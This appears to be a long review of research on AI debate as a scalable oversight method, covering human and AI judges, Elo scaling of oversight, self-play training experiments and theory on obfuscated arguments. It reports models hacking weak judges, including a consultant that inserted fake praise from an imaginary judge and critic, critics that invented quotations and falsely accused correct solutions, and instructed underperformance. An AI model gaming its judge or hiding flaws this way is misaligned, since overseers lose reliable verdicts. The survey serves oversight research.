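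One commenter, who had worked on zero-sum debate, said the set-up sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. The critic is allowed to agree with the proposer, and in these experiments it got no reward for winning. The results show that a weak judge can use a good second opinion, but they don't test whether rewarding the critic and proposer for beating each other would produce one. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours a judge whose guesses are evenly balanced. Elasky replied with plain accuracy figures. On that measure, debate still gained 10.8 and 10.9 points on logic and 7.6 on code with the stronger Qwen pair, but only 2.5 and 5.0 in the two successful mathematics tests.

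Others doubt that debaters should be opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) see a basic tension in debate, because it rewards models for persuading the judge. They propose that the models work through their disagreements together. The 2018 proposal made debate zero-sum to stop the players from agreeing on a plausible falsehood, so any cooperative version needs another defence against that.

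### People and models as judges

The judges in Michael's experiments had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists this among its limitations. People asked to judge an economic policy or a medical claim often do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate could change such opinions when they were wrong.

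They chose ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. About half of their 507 human judges began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a mistaken one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. Each judge picked the statement that seemed true, read the debaters' arguments and then picked again. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words.

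Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower and had more mistakes to correct, so the gap of about nine points between the final scores is a more cautious estimate of debate's advantage. The benefit was modest, since people still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time after reading a debate.

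Carro and colleagues found two simple ways to improve accuracy. When several people judged independently and the group took a majority vote, weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were also right more often, at 74.0% compared with 61.3% for the whole group. A training process could use only the confident verdicts, but it would lose the questions that people find hardest.

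AI judges did not benefit as reliably. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after it, while those with a true belief improved slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model told to believe something may keep that belief just because it is following instructions, so these results are probably a poor guide to how models handle their own mistakes.

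Discussion can make a panel of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of a mixed panel of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered that of seven copies of the same model.

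The difference between people and models matters because debate keeps some of Go's ability to simulate games without human judges only if a model of the judge can decide most debates. If debate corrects people but does not improve many AI judges, or makes them worse, the verdicts that can be produced in large enough numbers for training may be the less reliable ones. A model trained to imitate careful human judges might do better than these ready-made ones, but Carro and colleagues did not test that.

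### Rating judges like chess players

All these results depend on how much stronger the debaters are than the judge, and that gap is likely to grow. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured its effect with Elo ratings, as in chess. They gave each language model one rating as a judge, J, and another as a debater, D. The judge's chance of choosing the right side is then

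p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

Engels and colleagues had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds before a judge. They used 20 questions from each of four collections and counted a wrong verdict as a win for the debaters. If the judge and debater have equal ratings, the judge is right half the time. If the debater's rating is 400 points higher, the judge is right one time in eleven. The researchers then compared the two ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers.

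On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better or worse at misleading a judge. Results were similar on two of the other collections, while on the fourth both the judge and debater ratings were mostly flat. A more capable model argues better for the truth as well as for the falsehood, which helps explain the flat debater rating. That rating is encouraging in that stronger debaters did not overwhelm weaker judges. But it should have fallen if stronger debaters had made the truth easier to see, as Khan and colleagues found.

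Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the system was 400 points more capable than its overseer, with intermediate models between the two where that helped. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden killer, and 10.0% for finding backdoors in code. But a judge who tosses a coin is right in half of all debates, as Engels and colleagues point out, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate was therefore only 1.7 percentage points better than chance.

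The estimate also assumes that the lines stay straight up to a gap of 400 points, although the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The debaters had instructions to argue their assigned sides faithfully, whereas more capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Chess ratings are easier to trust over a wide gap because the rules decide who won, however far apart the players are.

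## Does training debaters against each other improve their answers?

The language models in most of those experiments were instructed to argue well but not trained on whether they won or lost. The direct test of debate as a training method is to reward two copies of a model for beating each other, then check whether the proposer's answers become more accurate.

The first attempts measured the judge's accuracy rather than the quality of the debaters' own answers. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic used self-play to train debaters based on its Claude 2 model, with questions about passages that the judge could see only in quotation. The debaters became more convincing, and the accuracy of a judge trained on the right answers at the same time rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge. Arnesen,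 Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while the debaters learned. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with debate but showed no such trend with consultancy. There was little sign that refutation mattered, since judges did almost as well (75% against 77%) when they read speeches for both sides by consultants who had never seen each other's arguments.

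Both studies assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the studies could show whether training helped the judge, but not whether it improved the answers a model would give on its own.

### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of that second question in August 2026. Their game has four steps:

1. The proposer receives a problem like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. It reasons in private and then writes a solution with a final answer.
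2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, just as a single network played both colours in AlphaGo Zero. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which does not learn during the experiment and can solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model being trained starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

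For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model by consultancy, with no critic, and with rewards based on the true answers. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems not seen in training.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consultancy | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovers about 45% of the gap between consultancy and training on true answers ((74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45). A ratio of two small differences is sensitive to noise, and the 77.30% figure for training on true answers comes from a single run. If that figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its uncertainty range, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate really has a higher peak than consultancy at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident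 because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The researchers care more about what happened after the peak. With consultancy, accuracy peaked and then declined, while with debate it levelled off and stayed there. A developer needs the true answers to find the peak, and without them would probably train a consultant for too long.

Accuracy fell in consultancy because the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues measured its reliability by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For a judge that accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones, it is

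(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

Suppose 75 answers in 100 are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is then 0.58. If the proposer learns to make wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.24. The share of correct verdicts drops only from 85% to 77%, so it would be a less sensitive warning that the judge is being misled. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily with consultancy while the proposer's reward kept rising. With debate, the coefficient remained stable for much longer.

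The consultant's methods were fairly crude. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 60% almost all of them did. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task was to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed. The consultant reasoned that any selection from letters 1 to 7 could be left, with letter 9 always coming first, which makes 2⁷ = 128 orders. It then added comments from an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic, and the real judge accepted the answer. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch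 or might receive it partway through the afternoon.

The proposers in debate did not develop this habit, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some of debate's stability might come from slower learning. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers made each update a quarter of the usual size, and only half of the training data taught the model to propose solutions. Slower learning could delay judge hacking, but it is harder to see how it would produce a higher peak.

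### Did self-play settle down?

A steady win rate doesn't rule out that self-play is cycling through strategies without improving, because both sides might be changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched proposers from each stage of training with critics from slightly earlier and later stages, at most 5% of the training run apart. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently.

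This pattern suggests that training had settled, because in a continuing cycle each side would keep finding ways to do better against the other's latest version. It doesn't show that the players were close to an equilibrium, since a critic from a different training run might still find weaknesses that none of these critics exploited. This is the reason for training against populations of opponents.

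The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words. Debate was less robust with this judge, but letting the proposer rebut the critique made up much of the difference. The judge's reliability held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with consultancy, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the standard judge, preliminary runs found no advantage in a rebuttal, and Elasky and colleagues had a similar result with untrained debaters. One possible explanation is that rebuttals become useful once critics have learned to bluff. With the weak judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, so the proposer had something to correct. The rebuttals were poorly reasoned too, and relied on capital letters and accusations.

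Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) examined whether it depends on the gap between the two or only on the judge's quality. He trained small models on school mathematics problems to produce answers that various fixed judges would accept, without a critic. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 pairings, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less by the end, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. In all but one pairing, the judge was also at least as large as the policy, so the study offers little evidence about the case that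 worries DeepMind, in which the judge is weaker.

### What the critics learned

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic had learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques, which is a form of judge hacking. This leaves the proposer with little to learn from, since nearly every solution loses.

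The remedy was a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it. Proposers reached similar accuracy under all three limits, although critics allowed 150 words were more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless a rule restrains the players. A drawback of their limit is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error that the judge would not have noticed.

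Telling the critic to be honest did not keep it honest through training. One set of instructions called it an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. Another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Critics with the first instructions often conceded early in training, but by the end they rarely did, and the two kinds of critic behaved alike. They pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but they also complained about supposed ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The reward of 1 − r was higher when the critic convinced the judge that a solution was wrong, even if the solution was correct.

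Rewards also overrode instructions to answer incorrectly. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes, it did so at first, though one solution mentioned that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A harmful goal learned in earlier training might be much harder to remove than an instruction in the prompt.

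In a separate account of the work, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because they use only the proposer's first answer after training. The critic's job is to search as hard as possible for flaws, like a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. The critic also has the advantage of speaking second, after seeing the whole solution, which makes the test harder for the proposer. The researchers were still disappointed by what their critics wrote, which included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge find a catastrophic flaw.

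In another reinforcement-learning experiment in 2026, the proposer kept improving even while the critic misled the judge. The proposer and critic were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other the proposer replied and the critic spoke again. Proposers in both versions became more accurate than those trained by consultancy, though less accurate than those trained on true answers. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the methods did about equally well. The experimenters ran each method only once, so the differences could partly be luck.

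In the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then denounced the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

The proposer could still learn because training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 30% and 10%. Most right answers now lose, but they win three times as often as wrong ones, so training still favours them. The proposer can't learn this way if the critic wins every time, as it nearly did in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

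Kenton and colleagues note that Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). DeepMind's problems left more room to improve at both solving them and criticising solutions. The two experiments also used different models, judges and rules, so it isn't clear which difference kept DeepMind's judge more reliable.

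DeepMind's critics may have been held back more by the judge than by their own ability. In a side experiment, the researchers used true answers to train a critic to say only whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too resistant to changing its initial judgment. The rules also make judging harder, because a flawed solution can still arrive at the right number. Pointing out a mistake therefore doesn't settle whether the final answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

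### Does the critic need to learn?

Adding a critic gives the judge a second opinion and the proposer an opponent that adapts to it. Only the second effect depends on self-play. To separate the two, the research group Arcadia Alignment replaced training with best-of-N, which means generating many answers and keeping the one that scores best. Best-of-N doesn't change the models, so the group can adjust how strongly it optimizes each player without a new training run.

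For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker model gave each combination of a solution s and a critique k a score J(s, k) between 0 and 1, its estimate that the solution was right. With perfect play, the proposer picks the solution that survives its worst critique:

max over s of (min over k of J(s, k)).

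This is the minimax rule from Go applied to a very small tree. The researchers modeled an imperfect player as one that draws n options at random and keeps the best. If the N options are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of keeping the one ranked r is (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions, the chance of keeping the top one is 2% when n is 1 and 18% when n is 10. For the critic, the ranking is reversed.

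Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater, and Qwen3.6-35B was the main judge. The 28 questions were programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 logic puzzles and proofs in Lean. When solutions to the programming problems were chosen by the judge's score alone, accuracy fell as scores rose, which is judge hacking without any training. Adding a critic reversed this trend. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and logic but hurt on the Lean proofs. On programming and logic, debate also beat letting the proposer think more on its own.

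The accuracy of the chosen solutions was about the same whether the critic made an ordinary attack or the best of ten. To see how this can happen, suppose the judge on its own gives a wrong solution 0.90 and a right one 0.85. After three different critiques, the wrong solution scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the right one scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The right solution now has the higher average, 0.7 to 0.6. If the critic always finds its best attack, the right solution leads by more, 0.6 to 0.1, but the judge chooses it in both cases.

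A follow-up analysis supported this explanation. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critiques had very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that optimising the critic is useless, because its estimates became noisier as the critic got stronger and could have missed a small benefit. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input on which the program failed.

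Even when a critique of this kind leads the judge to the correct verdict, its reasoning can be wrong. One program used an incorrect formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a network made up of a centre and two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, so it found no error in that case, and the judge gave the program a score of 0.59. A strong critique put the number at 4, and the judge correctly lowered the score to 0. The right number is 5, because the first step from the centre reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more on average.

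In preliminary runs at DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues used existing models as critics without training them. The results were similar to consultancy or worse, and the researchers concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a fixed critic was enough, but Kenton and colleagues give no figures for these runs, so this is weaker evidence than their main result.

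| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight votes after reasoning | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B, a one-word answer |
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Programs, logic puzzles and Lean proofs |
| Optimisation | Many steps of reinforcement learning | Selection from up to 20 samples, with no learning |
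| Fixed critic | Similar to consultancy or worse | About as good as an optimised critic |

The difference in optimisation seems the most likely explanation. Best-of-N can select only among solutions the model already produces, and it treats each question separately. A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. Kenton and colleagues saw signs that such tricks spread easily. When they cut the training set to a fifth, training on true answers generalised much less well to new problems, while training to convince the judge generalised nearly as well as before. They suggest that a judge's blind spots are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic presumably has constant blind spots too, and a proposer with enough training would find them.

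In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes an answer and a critic names one specific failing, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An external check decides whether the failing is real, so the critic gains little by inventing one. In programming, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the proposer learned to avoid them. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept learning. The proposer trained against the fixed critic solved 92.1% of the problems in a standard programming test, and the one trained against the learning critic solved 93.3%, compared with 91.5% before training. The benefit to the answers was therefore much smaller than the difference between the critics.

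The results for biographies were more mixed. The proposer with the fixed critic had a slightly larger share of correct facts than the one whose critic kept learning, 82.5% against 81.7%, but partly because it wrote less. It stated about 18 correct facts per biography, compared with about 22. When Wu and colleagues replaced the external check with random verdicts, the proposer became less accurate than it had been before training, so an adaptive critic was useful only with a reasonably reliable way to decide who was right.

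Other differences may also have mattered. Arcadia Alignment's fixed critic was as capable as its proposer, but a proposer in training can become more capable than a fixed critic. Programs may also be easier for an untrained critic to check, because it can try small inputs until one fails. To settle the matter, researchers could train the same proposer on the same problems and with the same judge, once with a fixed critic and once with a critic that learns. For now, it seems reasonable to think that having a critic at all provides much of the early benefit, and that a learning critic matters more as training continues.

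### Tasks with known answers

The researchers knew that the proposers had improved because every task in these experiments had answers that someone could check. Having the true answers also helped DeepMind design the game, because without them the researchers could not have seen that accuracy collapsed when there were no word limits. If the question were how to weigh one person's interests against another's, developers might notice that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but not that a stable, evenly matched game was training the proposer to give worse answers.

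DeepMind's judge could also solve two-thirds of the problems without help, which gave it some protection against persuasive mistakes. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones on subjective questions. They suggest that one way to study such questions is to train with small models and treat the answers of a more powerful model, which takes no part in the training, as correct. This would show whether debate moves a proposer closer to the stronger model's opinions, but people would still have to decide whether those opinions matched what they wanted. Kenton and colleagues envision future training in which people write the rules of the debate and audit the results but seldom judge individual answers. People's values would then affect the training mainly through the rules and audits.

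## Do the guarantees hold for players with limited computing power?

The theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE assumes that both players always find the best move, however much computing it takes. A critic with limited computing power may be able to detect that a conclusion is false but unable to find the flawed step it needs to challenge.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described meeting this problem while running debates between people on physics questions. They chose judges who had passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They fixed several faults in the rules. For example, if an event has a 98% chance of happening, a debater who puts the chance at 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98 times in 100, so they began scoring the probabilities instead of just picking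 a winner. But they could not fix one fault, which was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it isn't, but neither can find its factors. A dishonest proposer says that the number is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The critic knows that one of these statements is false, but to say which, it would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If it could do that in every round, it could factor the number.

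Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because a search for factors looks very different from an honest argument about a primality test. But they also give a general method from formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks another claim A that neither player can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. It then makes two statements, "A is true" and "if A is true, F is true". Exactly one is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The proposer can defend each statement in the same way, using a new unsettled claim each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, of which only one is false, and neither player has any idea which.

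Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check only one. The critic can only guess which step is false, so the proposer wins 99.9% of these debates with a false answer. An honest argument of the same length would always win. If the judge initially gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound and a 50% chance of having one false step, finding that the checked step is correct raises the probability that the argument is sound to only 50.03%. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 of the 1,000 steps.

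The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. One honest physics argument had about 30 subclaims when less than half of it was written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a subclaim to favour the honest side. A dishonest critic can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest critic would about an obfuscated one. A commenter suggested a further debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. But an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into steps a judge can check.

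Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish a conclusion only if random checks would expose a bad argument for it. The argument must be short enough to check, or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn it. They expect many important decisions to meet neither condition. Amplification has a similar problem, because a model can split a question into subquestions that it doesn't know how to answer. It is less clear how common bad arguments that escape random checks are, because Barnes and Christiano had not tested systematically whether other experts could find the flaws.

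### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one repair, in which the proposer writes out an entire calculation or argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic reads all of it and points to one step, and people judge only that step. An obfuscated argument fails because the critic can check the steps one at a time.

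The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. The theorem then covers any problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps, T, that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The honest player's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgments stays constant. The honest player wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This result depends on competition between the players. A single prover was enough in Adi Shamir's 1990 theorem, but that theorem fails if the calculation has to consult a black box such as human judgment.

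A second version allows for disagreement among people. In the paper's example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. For one study, the proposer predicts that three-quarters of people would call it flawed. If the critic objects, the question goes to human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

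This version also assumes that if the share of people who say yes to any question shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. Without this assumption, tiny errors in thousands of predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The number of human judgments grows with K². It doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it may still be enormous. With K equal to 1, the published protocol would put the disputed step to people about 20 million times, although constants in proofs like this are usually much larger than necessary.

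The main limitation is that someone has to write the argument out. For example, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of a large program works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be quite short in a form an AI system can judge but far too long to produce in a form people can judge. Supervising such a system would require the debaters to explore only part of the long version, and the problem of hidden flaws would return.

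### Putting probabilities on subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into subclaims but turns the critic into an estimator, which says how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The proposer (the "prover" of the title) chooses which subclaim to examine next.

Suppose the claim is that a drug works, and everyone agrees to accept this if at least two of three trials support it, which all three do. A debate with one round of splitting would go as follows.

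1. The proposer says that the drug works. The estimator puts the probability at 60%.
2. The proposer says that 60% is too low and offers the three trials as subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each trial a 90% chance of supporting the drug. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least two do is 97.2%. The estimator has contradicted its earlier figure by 37.2 points in the direction the proposer predicted, so the proposer gains. It would have lost the same amount if it had said "too high".
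4. The proposer picks a trial and says that 90% is also too low. People examine the trial and find that it supports the drug, so the proposer gains for the last 10 points.

Gains at later steps count for more. In this example, a gain at the last step counts in full, and the gain from the contradiction in step 3 counts for two-thirds. The proposer also starts with a payoff of four-ninths of the probability that the estimator first gave to its answer. The table shows the proposer's average total payoff, which equals the estimator's average loss.

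| Estimator's figures | Opening payment | Contradiction | Human verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the drug and for each trial | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 60% for the drug, 90% for each trial | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 60% for the drug, 57% for each trial | 0.27 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The estimator loses least by being honest. In the third row, its estimates are consistent, since 57% for each trial implies about 60% for the drug, but it loses more when people look at a trial.

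Now consider the argument with one false step in 1,000. The estimator can consistently assign each step a 99.9% chance of being right while treating the conclusion as false and exactly one step as wrong. If the proposer picks a step at random and claims that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 almost every time and loses 0.999 once in a thousand, which averages zero. To do better, the proposer would have to know where its own flaw is. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps, because uncertainty about the flaw now puts the proposer at a disadvantage.

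But a dishonest estimator could give the same figures for a sound argument of 1,000 steps, and the honest proposer would gain only 0.001 by exposing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The value of ρ is 1.5 for the three trials, 4 for a majority vote among many studies of which two-thirds support the drug, and 1,000 for a conclusion that needs all 1,000 steps to be right.

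The main theorem guarantees an honest proposer a certain average payoff against any estimator, if the proposer can answer every subclaim and knows a stable way to split the question. It also shows that for any strategy a proposer might use, some estimator limits the average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the proposer answers correctly. This estimator needs more computing power than the proposer, by a factor that includes 2³ᵍ for g subclaims per round. That term is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

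The second part doesn't require stability, so a proposer with an unstable argument tends to lose even if its claim is true. This is the safer way to fail, but it excludes many true claims, including those that rest on long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims in Lean and keeping this kind of debate for vaguer ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

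### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

In October 2026, Li and colleagues presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The critic again chooses the subclaim, but it may first object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, the proposer loses at once.

Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. If a proposer says that 50 papers do, the critic can object that the argument is very fragile, since one mistake would overturn it. Now suppose the proposer says that two-thirds of the papers support the claim. If the claim is false, the proposer must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. The critic doesn't need to know which papers these are, because picking at random from the alleged supporters gives at least a one in four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of finding one.

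If each paper's reliability depends on 99 further subclaims, and so on for d levels, the critic's chance of ending at a false statement is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ equal to 4 and five levels, this minimum is about one in 1,000. The full tree has 9.5 billion statements at the bottom. The players would have to repeat the debate a few thousand times to be fairly sure of catching a false claim, which is a lot for people but perhaps manageable for a model of the judge.

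This guarantee is stronger than the 2025 one in two ways. It holds for every question instead of on average. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the estimator in the earlier theorem has to adapt to a particular proposer. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but report no experiments to test this.

They also prove that no debate protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. A conclusion that depends on 1,000 separate human judgments all being right therefore requires on the order of 1,000 judgments. Reducing that number would require knowing something about how people judge, or finding a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

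### What a judge can miss

The wrong answer can also win when the debaters know everything, if the judge can't take in enough information. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is correct in every Nash equilibrium. In their simplest model, the debaters can only reveal true facts, and the judge draws the right conclusions from them. If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal everything that matters.

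Shorter debates can fail badly. For example, suppose a judge must decide whether the number of heads among 21 coins is even. If each debater can reveal only ten coins, the judge will see 20 of them and still have no better than a 50% chance of being right.

The failure comes from restricting the debaters to single facts. If a proposer could write down whether the count was even after each coin, the critic could point to a wrong line and the judge would need to check only that line. In their 2026 paper on how much a judge must read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues generalise this idea. If a circuit of s simple logic gates can answer a question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates. If the answer can depend on every one of n bits of input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and reading at random lowers this minimum by at most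 three bits. These results limit only the number of bits the judge reads, and one bit may be the answer to a question that people find very hard. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

All these protocols end with a human answer that the theorem assumes is correct. Random disagreement is fairly easy to handle, as in the caffeine example, but a bias that most people share becomes part of the "right" answer. Whether judges' errors are systematic therefore matters a great deal for questions about values. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues, who show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

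Diversity matters because voting only cancels errors that the judges don't share. If seven judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 87% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same mistakes. Voting helped the people in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but no way of combining AI judges made a group significantly more accurate.

### An equilibrium that training may not reach

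The theorem on prover–estimator debate guarantees that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs one by assigning equal probability to every possible set of answers, then correcting the probabilities wherever the proposer could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, so the procedure "cannot be run", according to the paper's appendix. The theorem also concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For training in practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the proposer, so that the proposer always learns against something close to a best response.

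Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails*, using questions about passages several thousand words long. Both players began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with one billion parameters, and larger models judged the final subclaims. Training ran for up to 100 iterations and updated the estimator in every iteration but the proposer only in every fifth, so the proposer had at most about 20 updates.

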